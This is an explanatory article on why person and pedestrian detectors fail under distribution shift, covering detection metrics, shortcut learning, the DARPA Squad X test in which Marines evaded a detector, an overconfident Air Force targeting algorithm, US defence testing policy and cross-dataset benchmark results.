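# Why person detectors fail in unfamiliar conditions, and how such failures are found before deployment

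## How person detectors work and what distribution shift does to them

A person detector is a vision model that finds the people in an image. A car or robot that relies on one may drive into anyone the model misses. Such machines are already in use. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that 20 carmakers have met a pledge to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. This function brakes without the driver's input when it predicts an imminent collision, and in many cars it covers pedestrians as well as other vehicles. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) describe robots from their firm, Gritt Robotics, that move among crews installing solar panels on building sites, where a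 worker may be kneeling behind a pile of material.

### From image to boxes

An image reaches the model as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The largest part of the detector, the backbone, passes this grid through many layers of filters. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as a head above a pair of shoulders. The backbone outputs numbers called features. A second part, the neck, merges fine and coarse features so that the same model can handle a person who fills the frame and a person far down the road. A third part, the head, turns the features at each position into a candidate box with a score. Engineers train the detector on thousands of images in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. Training adjusts the network's weights, including those in the filters,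 until its boxes roughly agree with the drawn ones.

Older detectors did this in two stages, first proposing regions that might contain an object and then classifying each region. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for cars and robots. The best-known family is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current member of the family with two heads, one of which outputs 8,400 candidates per image. Each candidate has four numbers for the box and one score for each object class.

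Most of those candidates lie on empty background, and several usually lie on the same person. Many detectors therefore run a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression, which sorts the candidates by score, keeps the best one, deletes any other that overlaps it heavily, and repeats. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives 0.7 as a typical overlap limit for region proposals (the overlap measure is defined below). In a crowd, this step can delete the box of a real person who stands almost directly behind another. YOLO26 has a second head that is trained to produce one box per object, needs no clean-up and returns at most 300 detections per image.

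Each surviving box carries a confidence score between 0 and 1. According to the textbook, the original YOLO defines this score as the probability that the box contains an object, times the probability that the object belongs to the class in question, times the overlap between the predicted and the true box. The true box is unknown in use, so the network estimates the whole product from the image. Training does not guarantee that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a person is there. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a reconnaissance robot, does not treat detector scores as calibrated probabilities. It also notes that comparing scores with outcomes cannot replace counting missed objects, because an object without a box has no score.

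The last step is a threshold. The developer picks a number, and the software discards every box that scores below it.

### When a box counts as a find

To grade a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the ones annotators drew. The usual overlap test is intersection over union (IoU). For a predicted box b and a drawn box g,

IoU(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / area(b ∪ g),

that is, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a study of pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars, use the common rule that an IoU of at least 0.5 makes a find. They go through the predictions from the highest score down and match each to the drawn box it overlaps most. Each person can count as found only once, so a second box on the same person is a false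 alarm.

The rule is stricter than it looks. Suppose a drawn box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the side. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the person counts as found. At 20 pixels to the side, the IoU is 3,000 / 7,000, or 0.43, and the grader records a missed person and a false alarm, even though the detector responded to something there. The difference between those two boxes might not matter much to a braking system. A published miss rate therefore counts both people the detector overlooked and people it boxed badly.

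Once the matching is done, the measures are simple counts:

- recall = people found / people present
- miss rate = people missed / people present = 1 − recall
- precision = correct boxes / all boxes the detector kept

False alarms are boxes that match no person. Recall does not count them, so a detector that covered the image with boxes of every size would have very high recall and be useless. Benchmarks therefore tend to use measures that combine missed people and false alarms. Average precision summarises precision over the range of recall as the threshold varies. The log-average miss rate, which Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) use in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, averages the miss rate over a range of false alarms per image. However, a deployed detector runs at one threshold, and a good average over many thresholds does not show how many people it misses at that one.

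### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold removes boxes. Some of those are false alarms and some are people, so false alarms fall and the miss rate rises, or at best stays where it was. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured the second effect on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities, with eight detectors. Four of them, with their miss rates at each threshold:

| Detector | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
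|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

The results at threshold 0 make every model look better than it is, because when every box is kept, some land on people by luck. It is more striking that the same threshold is evidently much stricter for some models than for others. Cascade R-CNN and F2DNet had trained on pedestrian images and the two YOLO models on general photographs, yet F2DNet also loses more than a third of the people at 0.75.

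The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *COOL* (2026), a project on robots that learn which object belongs to whom, put precision first because false detections could make its robot misbehave. With its chosen model and threshold, it found 88 of 158 objects in an office, a recall of 56%, with about two false alarms. That trade-off is sensible for finding a lost mug but would be alarming for detecting people. False alarms can also be dangerous on the road. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-press report of November 2026, describes drivers' complaints that shadows from overpasses had triggered automatic brakes, and an open US investigation into 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks, some of which came to a complete stop in a travel lane. These complaints concern whole braking systems on trucks, not person detectors specifically, but they show why a manufacturer cannot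 simply set the threshold near zero.

Developers often choose the threshold on a small set of images held back from training, but a threshold that balances precision and recall well on those images may not do so on others. Agarwal and colleagues used 50 images from a public construction dataset and chose 0.45, the value that gave the best balance. Recall on those images was 87.5%. At the same threshold, the detector found 54.6% of standing figures in computer-rendered building scenes. This was a hard test, because the model had only 200 construction images for its final round of training and rendered figures are not photographs.

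Raising the threshold also increases the miss rate more for some people than for others. In the European street images, people with straight legs held close together, as when waiting at a kerb, were harder to detect than people in mid-stride. For YOLOv12-X, the gap in miss rate was 4.6 percentage points at threshold 0 and 15.7 points at 0.75. Boxes around people who are harder to detect tend to have lower scores, so a rising threshold removes them first.

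### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying the problem, treats all the data as a mixture of groups whose proportions differ between training and use.

The same idea gives a formula for missed people. Divide the people a detector encounters into n subgroups that do not overlap, such as standing and kneeling. Let qᵢ be the share of people in subgroup i and rᵢ the detector's miss rate for that subgroup. The expected overall miss rate is

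M = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% for standing people and 60% for kneeling people, and that 2% of the people in the test images are kneeling and the rest are standing. Overall recall in the test is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%. If the developer then installs the detector on a building site where 30% of the people are kneeling, recall falls to 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%, even though the model has not changed. Out of every thousand people, the detector misses 57 in the test, 8 of them kneeling, and 155 on the site, 120 of them kneeling.

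A developer would have had little warning from the test's overall recall, which would still have been 93.1% if the detector had missed every kneeling person. A test with 1,000 people would include only 20 who were kneeling, so even measuring recall on them separately would give an estimate accurate only to within about 20 percentage points.

The share of a posture can differ by as much between real datasets. Agarwal and colleagues found that, after automatic filtering, low poses (kneeling, squatting and deeply bent postures) made up 0.95% of the people in images from their own site cameras and 10.5% of those in an outside construction dataset. The two sources differed in camera placement, the work in progress and the choice of images, and neither figure measures how often workers on a typical site kneel.

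If primes mark the values in use, the change in the miss rate splits into two sums:

M′ − M = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ) rᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ (r′ᵢ − rᵢ).

The sum with q′ᵢ − qᵢ is the effect of changed shares. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift, and the building site is an example. A developer who knows the recall for each subgroup needs only an estimate of the new shares to calculate the drop in recall in advance.

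The sum containing r′ᵢ − rᵢ is the effect of changed miss rates. The mix of people may be the same as in the test, but something makes them harder to find. If dusk lowered recall for standing people in the invented example from 95% to 80%, overall recall would drop to 79.6% even with the kneeling share still at 2%. This drop can't be calculated from the old test results, so someone has to collect images at dusk to measure it.

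Subgroups that never appeared in the training or test data are a worse problem, because no miss rate has been measured for them. Suppose a tenth of the people on a new site belong to such a subgroup, while the others have the 5.7% miss rate from the first test. The overall miss rate could then be anywhere between 5.1% and 15.1%, and the test results cannot narrow that range. Methods for out-of-distribution detection are meant to flag inputs from such subgroups while the system runs. Koh and colleagues call the task of coping with new groups domain generalization. They also allow for hybrid cases, such as a group that is present in training but very rare. Kneeling workers, at 1 or 2%, are probably such a case.

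*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in a model's average error into covariate shift, in which the inputs change, and outcome shift, in which the correct answer for a given input changes. In person detection nearly all shift is covariate shift, because a picture of a kneeling worker shows a person whatever site it comes from. The exceptions are mostly differences in labelling, such as whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian. The finer division in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) is more useful here because it separates an increase in hard but familiar examples from poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. The invented building site is closer to the first case, and a worker in a posture that no annotator had labelled is closer to the second.

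Distribution shift does not always reduce performance. Koh and colleagues also looked at datasets in which the data clearly changed but performance did not drop, including one for object recognition in driving scenes across different locations. If a new site looks different from the training images, that is a reason to measure the detector's performance there, but it does not by itself show that the detector will do worse.

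### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, partly explains why r is so high for people whom any human observer would spot at once. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change.

The clearest documented case comes from medicine. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did well on new scans from those hospitals but surprisingly poorly on scans from others. The network could recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff had placed in the picture. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, and it had learned rather little about pneumonia.

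The training procedure did nothing to discourage this. It penalises wrong answers, so two rules that give the same answers on every training image receive the same penalty, even if a doctor would prefer one of them. The ordinary test does not help, because developers usually split one pool of images at random into training and test parts, and any coincidence in the pool appears in both. Developers can distinguish the rules only by using images in which the coincidence does not hold. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, because systematic biases persist in them too.

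The coincidences in images of people are easy to guess. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) reports that about 85% of the people in COCO, a public photo collection used to train many detectors, are upright. Driving datasets are narrower in other ways. Hasan and colleagues count only 1,273 different people in the 42,782 images of the Caltech pedestrian dataset, which was recorded from a single vehicle in Los Angeles. A detector that looked only for tall, narrow shapes on a pavement would do quite well on such data.

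It is harder to establish which cue a given detector uses. Ono holds that standard detectors depend on shape, while Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that image classifiers rely heavily on texture and largely ignore overall shape. Both could be right, because the models and tasks differ. Ono also has an interest in his claim, since he is proposing an alternative to standard detectors. Either way, the network has learned some feature that correlates with people in its training images, and how well it detects people in deployment depends on how far that correlation holds there.

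### What changes around people

Posture is the most obvious thing to vary. A person who kneels or lies down has a different outline, is fewer pixels tall and may hide their own legs. In Ono's simulated rescue scene, the best ordinary detector reached an average precision of 53.8%, against 93.5% for his own method, which detects people by how their clothing fibres reflect light rather than by their shape. The comparison is Ono's own, and he presents the method as a complement to ordinary detectors.

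Clothing can also affect detection. Ono's camera recognised 71 of 84 sample garments outdoors in clear weather, so it might miss a person wearing one of the other 13, whatever their posture. A detector that depends on outlines has trouble with clothes that change the shape of the body, such as a long cape or a costume.

Poor light removes information from an image before the model processes it. A dark coat against a dark road leaves little contrast, and camera noise obscures some of it. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the US road safety agency cited systems that perform poorly in low light and at high speeds when it proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking standard from 2029 to 2031.

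Objects can cover part of a person or change their outline. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, was associated with a miss rate about 21 percentage points higher on average at a threshold of 0.25. The increase was 12 points for upper-body joints and about 5 for parts of the head. People are therefore harder to detect behind a parked car that leaves only their head and shoulders visible. Carrying something does not always make a person harder to detect, however. People with bent elbows, who are often holding a phone or pushing a cart, were easier to detect than people with straight arms.

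Backgrounds can cause a network to miss an object or report one that isn't there. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Similarly, a person detector might miss a pedestrian on a motorway, because few training images show pedestrians there, or report a nonexistent one on a busy pavement.

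Finally, the camera's position affects how people appear. From a drone, a standing adult is mostly head and shoulders, and from a low robot, mostly legs. Distance also matters because people far from the camera have small boxes. Jocher and colleagues explain that the usual training rule for YOLO models credits only grid points inside the box drawn around a person. A very small box may contain no grid point, so that person contributes nothing to training. YOLO26 avoids this by enlarging tiny boxes for this step only.

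Even with only three settings each, these six conditions form 729 combinations, so a dataset that covers every individual setting may still have no images of a kneeling person in a dark coat at night.

### Identification and deliberate evasion

A person detector locates people in an image but does not identify them. It outputs a box labeled "person" around each one it finds. Identification software compares a face or a way of walking with stored examples and returns a name or a match. It often runs on the detector's boxes, so it cannot identify anyone the detector misses, but its own typical error is confusing one person with another.

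Deliberate evasion also differs from the shifts described so far because the person chooses how to act to avoid detection. Workers kneel because the bolt is near the ground, and the detector's miss rate on the site is the average M over whatever people are doing. Someone trying to evade the detector can seek out the subgroup with the highest miss rate and join it. The relevant miss rate is then the largest rᵢ, which is 40% in the invented example, compared with an average of 5.7%. An evader can also create a subgroup that no dataset contains. Geirhos and colleagues note that image changes too small for a human to see can derail a network's predictions, but a person on foot may not need such subtle changes.

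## Marines against a person detector: the DARPA Squad X test

US Marines evaded a person detector in a well-known game against a robot from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Phil Root, who managed the project at DARPA, later described the game to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, who recounted it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023).

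The Squad X project was meant to give infantry squads robots and sensors that would warn them of people approaching, including in cities. Root thought people were harder to recognise than vehicles. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes a passage from the book in which he says that a tank looks like a tank even when it is moving, but a walking person looks different from a standing one, and a person carrying a weapon looks different again.

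### Six days of walking and one day of tricks

A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it before it detected them. All eight succeeded, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023). Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly the whole time. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. The article doesn't explain how the other three did it.

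Scharre thinks the model failed because it had learned to detect people walking, and the Marines were doing something else. If he is right, this was an unusually clean distribution shift, because the squad and the robot were apparently the same and the main change overnight was in how the Marines behaved.

The two men who somersaulted were in plain view, but their posture and movement differed from walking. A rolling body is low and round, and its head is often below its hips. Six days of walking would have included no somersaults, so nobody had measured how often the detector missed people doing them. This is probably the easiest of the tricks to fix with more training images, because the person is visible in the picture.

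The cardboard box is a different problem, an extreme case of occlusion in which the camera may see no part of the person. A model that processes one image at a time could reasonably report a box and no people. A human guard would see through the trick because boxes don't normally move across a traffic circle or have giggling coming from inside them. More photographs of people would help very little, so the engineers would need to use movement, sound or another kind of sensor to detect the person.

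The Marine with the fir tree combined occlusion with a misleading background. Branches break up a person's outline, and trees appear as scenery in many outdoor images, where training penalises a detector for drawing a box around them. He was still walking, however, as he had presumably done for the previous six days.

Surprisingly, the system failed for the whole of each approach. Suppose a somersaulting Marine took ten minutes to cover 300 metres and the system checked one image per second. If it had only a 1% chance of finding him in each image, independently of the others, it would have had a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰) of finding him at least once. Most of the approach may have been out of the sensor's range, or the software may have needed several detections in a row to raise an alarm. Otherwise, the errors were not independent, and the model repeated the same mistake because each image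 showed the same unfamiliar shape. Checking more images of the same trick does not reduce that kind of error much.

### What the story cannot establish

This account relies on one man's recollection. DARPA has published no model, dataset, threshold or false-alarm rate for the test, and eight people are too few to estimate a miss rate for any of the tricks.

The most important gap in the story is that nobody walks up to the robot normally on the seventh day. If the system would have missed an ordinary walker too, the somersaults and the box don't explain why it failed. The engineers might have set a very high threshold to suppress false alarms, for example, or the model might have been poor at everything. It is also unclear which sensors the robot used. The system Lockheed Martin tested for Squad X in early 2019 combined cameras with ground radar and electronic surveillance tools, some of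 them simulated (DARPA, *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace*, 2019).

A DARPA spokesperson, who had not read the book, told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to "an early prototype test" in the Squad X Core Technologies programme. The spokesperson said that detection exceeded expectations in the next experiment, which took place in a far more challenging environment. Such an improvement is plausible, but DARPA has an interest in reporting it and gave no figures for either test.

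The spokesperson's answer also helps to date the test. DARPA chose the first nine organisations for that programme in December 2015, according to *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015). Root had left the office that ran Squad X by June 2019, according to his DARPA biography, *Dr. Phil Root*. The game therefore probably took place between those dates. It may well have come before the field tests that began in 2018 at Twentynine Palms, California, but this is only a guess from circumstantial details. Those tests belonged to a later programme, a fir tree would have been hard to find at the desert site, and DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes the tests without mentioning any such game.

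Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The system is now at least seven years old, and the story is not evidence about the miss rate of any current detector.

### Edge cases and people who look for them

Scharre said in the same interview that there will always be edge cases like these, and that the real problem for armed forces is that their opponents keep adapting.

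The first claim is almost impossible to refute. Engineers could add somersaults, boxes and fir trees to the training data, but a sceptic could always propose another trick, and no finite test can show that none is left. The claim is weaker than it sounds, though, because it doesn't address how many edge cases remain or how hard they are to exploit. A detector that missed only people who somersaulted for 300 metres would still be quite useful to a squad, since an attacker who moved that way would arrive dizzy and slow. The cardboard box is more worrying because it takes almost no effort to use.

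The game supports the second claim better. The Marines were only trying to win, and within a day they had found several methods that worked. They did not need the visual patterns that researchers have designed to defeat detectors. However, they had six days in front of the system to notice what it responded to, and an enemy might not have that chance.

Opponents matter so much because an average miss rate puts almost no limit on what they can achieve. The overall miss rate M adds up qᵢrᵢ, share times miss rate, over all subgroups. None of these terms can be negative, so no single one can exceed the total:

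qᵢrᵢ ≤ M, and therefore rᵢ ≤ M / qᵢ.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of the people in a large random test. If a subgroup makes up half of those people, its miss rate can be at most 10%. If a subgroup makes up 5% or less, the detector could be missing everyone in it. People who somersault make up none of the test, so the result puts no limit on their miss rate. Testing on ten times as many images of the same kind would give a more precise value for M but would not change these limits.

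An opponent who finds such a gap can use it again. Once a box has hidden two Marines from the detector, for example, the rest of the squad can use boxes too.

Researchers can look for some of these gaps in data they already have. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) presents OODSelect, a procedure that searches a test set for subsets where models fail in ways hidden by the overall score. The paper provides such subsets for several public collections, including WILDS. Such a search can only find subsets that are in the data, so it could not have found the Marines' tricks, which nobody had photographed beforehand.

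The remaining method is to ask people to try to defeat the system. This produces examples of failure but no miss rate, because the testers don't choose their methods at random. A successful attempt proves that the detector has a weakness, but if the testers don't succeed, the detector may be robust or they may have been unimaginative, short of time or badly informed about how it works.

Small changes could have made Root's game much more informative. Some of the Marines could have walked normally as a comparison, and the engineers could have recorded the confidence scores and counted false alarms over the same hours. After retraining the model on the successful tricks, they could have brought in a new squad, because a detector that catches the old tricks may still miss new ones. Soldiers also learn from such exercises. Staff Sergeant Andrew Hall, a Marine who advised the later Squad X experiments,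 told DARPA that they let Marines see what the technology could do "and, more specifically, what it can't do".

### An Air Force algorithm that was confident and wrong

A second military example involved missiles rather than people, and nobody was trying to defeat the system. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in December 2021, and Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks. An experimental target recognition program had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was now accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", in Simpson's words, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

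Simpson did not define accuracy, so the 25% could be the share of missiles the program found or the share of its reports that were correct. The 90% could be an average confidence score or the share of answers that the program rated as reliable. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which is more than the "subtle tweak" Defense One describes. The angle is a plausible cause of the poor result, but the test as Simpson described it cannot separate the effects of the three changes. He described a test with a second set of sensor data, which Military Times later overstated by writing that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions".

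Even so, a gap of about 65 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is too large to blame on loose wording. It matters for person detectors because engineers often expect a model in unfamiliar conditions to give its mistakes low confidence scores, so that a threshold can remove the worst ones or a human can check the doubtful cases. In Simpson's example the scores apparently stayed high, and no reasonable threshold would have removed most of the errors. The Marines exposed the opposite problem, because a detector that reports nobody gives the operator no box or score to check.

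Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One cites, attributes this kind of brittleness to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery but very little of any other kind. Pictures of people are far easier to collect than pictures of foreign missiles, but Squad X shows that six days of collecting them can still produce very uniform data.

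### What US defence policy requires

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requirement fits the Marines' game well. A cardboard box is a practicable countermeasure, but a test planner might not have considered 300 metres of somersaults realistic, which is a good reason to let the opposing team choose its own methods.

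An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive required measures that would "ensure" such performance and did not mention countermeasures. Scharre (2023) called the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. The new wording is arguably more honest, since no test can ensure that a system will withstand every trick, but it also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive also says operators must have training that helps them understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions.

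The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a sensor that only warns a squad of someone approaching would probably fall outside it. What counts as a weapon system is now disputed, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as one. Under that definition, a person detector inside such software would also have to be tested against adversaries who adapt.

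The text may also change soon, if it hasn't already. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. The deadline fell in early September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and no revised text seems to have been made public since. The 2023 wording is therefore the best available guide to what the Pentagon requires.

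Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause incidents, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Such adversaries would want the system to attack the wrong people, so a test that counted only the people the detector missed would not be enough.

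A Senate committee has approved a bill that would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for this testing, and the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

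Besides the directive, the Pentagon relies on softer guidance, including a 2021 memo that applies to AI projects more broadly and sets out six tenets for responsible AI, among them verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and that some projects were at an early stage. However, four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach project teams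 about the tenets was allowed to hire ten people but had three in February.

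## Pedestrian detectors tested on another dataset's images

Researchers can measure distribution shift without a field trial by running a cross-dataset test, in which they train a detector on one public dataset and test it on another without further training. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) reported such tests on two detectors, but most researchers kept publishing scores from a single dataset. Cross-dataset tests became central with the 2020 study by Hasan and colleagues, who compared eight detectors, five of them designed or adapted for pedestrians.

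### The datasets

The Caltech dataset comes from ten hours of video filmed from a single vehicle in Los Angeles. CityPersons has street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. EuroCity Persons covers 31 cities in 12 European countries by day and night, but Hasan and colleagues used only the daytime images. They also trained detectors on two broader collections. CrowdHuman contains photographs from the web, and Wider Pedestrian mixes surveillance and street images.

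| Dataset | Images | People | People per image | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 42,782 | 13,674 | 0.32 | 1,273 |
| CityPersons (training part) | 2,975 | 19,238 | 6.47 | 19,238 |
| EuroCity Persons (day) | 21,795 | 201,323 | 9.2 | 201,323 |
| CrowdHuman | 15,000 | 339,565 | 22.64 | 339,565 |
| Wider Pedestrian | 90,000 | 287,131 | 3.2 | 287,131 |

Caltech has the most images of the three driving datasets but by far the fewest different people. Each person appears about 11 times on average, so a detector gets many examples of nearly the same clothing and gait.

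### How the benchmarks score a detector

The usual score is the log-average miss rate. The tester varies the threshold and records the miss rate at different rates of false alarms, from one per hundred images to one per image. The score is the geometric mean of the miss rates at points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, by convention nine of them:

L = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m₉)^(1/9).

For a simpler case with three points, suppose a detector misses 20% of people at 0.01 false alarms per image, 10% at 0.1 and 5% at 1. Then L = (0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 10%, and a lower L is better.

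With a camera that takes 20 images a second, even the strict end of this range means a false alarm every five seconds on average. A car's braking system would therefore need a higher threshold or an extra check, such as waiting for detections in several images in a row.

Headline scores also cover only the "reasonable" subset, which is people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Detectors do far worse on people who are harder to see. Six detectors in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) score between 8.8% and 11.0% on the reasonable subset of CityPersons, and between 46.6% and 53.3% on people less than 65% visible.

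The CityPersons annotators sorted people by posture into pedestrians (walking, running or standing), riders, sitting people and people in unusual postures. Zhang and colleagues put pedestrians at 83% of the total, riders at 10% and sitting people at 5%. Only pedestrians count towards the score, so a detector could miss every sitting person without affecting its published result.

### Results on the other dataset

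The table shows the log-average miss rate on the reasonable subset for all eight detectors. Caltech is the easier test, so the fair comparison is between two detectors trained on different images and tested on the same ones.

| Detector | Backbone | Caltech test, trained on Caltech | Caltech test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on Caltech |
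|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRCNN, adapted for pedestrians | VGG-16 | 8.7% | 21.1% | 15.4% | 46.9% |
| FRCNN, not adapted | VGG-16 | 12.2% | 17.6% | 24.1% | 52.4% |
| ALFNet | ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| CSP | ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| PRNet | ResNet-50 | – | 10.7% | 10.8% | – |
| BGCNet | HRNet | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
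| Cascade R-CNN | HRNet | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

Four specialised detectors (the adapted FRCNN, ALFNet, CSP and BGCNet) had more than twice the error on Caltech when trained on CityPersons as when trained on Caltech itself. The error of Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose detector that filters its candidate boxes through several heads in sequence, rose from 6.2% to 8.8%. Hasan and colleagues call this comparable, although it is an increase of about two-fifths. After training on CityPersons, Cascade R-CNN had the lowest error of the eight detectors, whereas two of the specialised detectors had easily beaten it after training on Caltech.

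Every detector's error rose in the other direction, when it was trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. The lowest error was 36.5%, and BGCNet's rose from 8.8% to 41.4%. Changing datasets doesn't always raise error this much. Zhang and colleagues had trained an adapted Faster R-CNN on CityPersons and tested it on KITTI, another German driving dataset. Its error there was 8.7%, compared with 8.4% for the same model trained on KITTI.

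### Designs tuned to one benchmark

Hasan and colleagues blame the detectors' designs for part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues had earlier, unintentionally, shown how a design can come to fit one dataset. They made five changes to a standard Faster R-CNN and cut its error on Caltech from 21.0% to 10.3%, measured with older labels than those used in the table above. One change was to base the sizes of the detector's candidate boxes on the sizes of people in Caltech, where more than 70% of pedestrians are between 50 and 100 pixels tall. This is a sensible way to do well on Caltech, but it also fits the detector to how far pedestrians were from the car in that dataset.

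The two FRCNN rows differ only in such adaptations, so comparing them tests this explanation. When the detector was trained on CityPersons, the adaptations lowered its error on CityPersons from 24.1% to 15.4% but raised its error on Caltech from 17.6% to 21.1%, as the explanation predicts. When it was trained on Caltech, the adapted version did better on both datasets, so the evidence supports the explanation only for training on CityPersons.

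A second comparison is between BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN, which both use the HRNet backbone. BGCNet did better than Cascade R-CNN on both datasets when the detectors had trained on them but worse on both when they had not, a reversal that the backbone can't explain.

For CSP, though, an older backbone apparently accounted for more than half of the gap that had looked like a fault in its specialised design. When both detectors were trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, CSP's error was 3.3 percentage points higher than Cascade R-CNN's. Hasan and colleagues then gave CSP the same HRNet backbone, which cut its error from 12.1% to 10.1% and the gap to 1.3 points.

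With HRNet, CSP scored 19.6% on EuroCity Persons after training on CityPersons and 19.4% after training on EuroCity Persons itself, against 17.4% and 6.9% for Cascade R-CNN. CSP's two scores are close because it did poorly even after training on EuroCity Persons, not because it generalised well. A likely reason is the shape of its boxes. In Caltech and CityPersons every box has the same ratio of width to height, and Hasan and colleagues list CSP among the designs that constrain this ratio. The ratio isn't fixed in EuroCity Persons, so CSP may have detected many people there with boxes that overlapped the annotated ones too little to count.

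### Training data without enough variety

The other explanation is that driving datasets have too few people per image and too little variety. Cascade R-CNN's results on CityPersons appear to support this, since its error was 10.9% after training on EuroCity Persons and 11.2% after training on CityPersons itself. But the same group later pointed out that the two datasets have similar camera positions, image resolutions and regions, so this was a mild shift. On EuroCity Persons, the detector's error was 17.4% after training on CityPersons, compared with 6.9% after training on EuroCity Persons. For people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, the errors were 40.5% and 12.6%.

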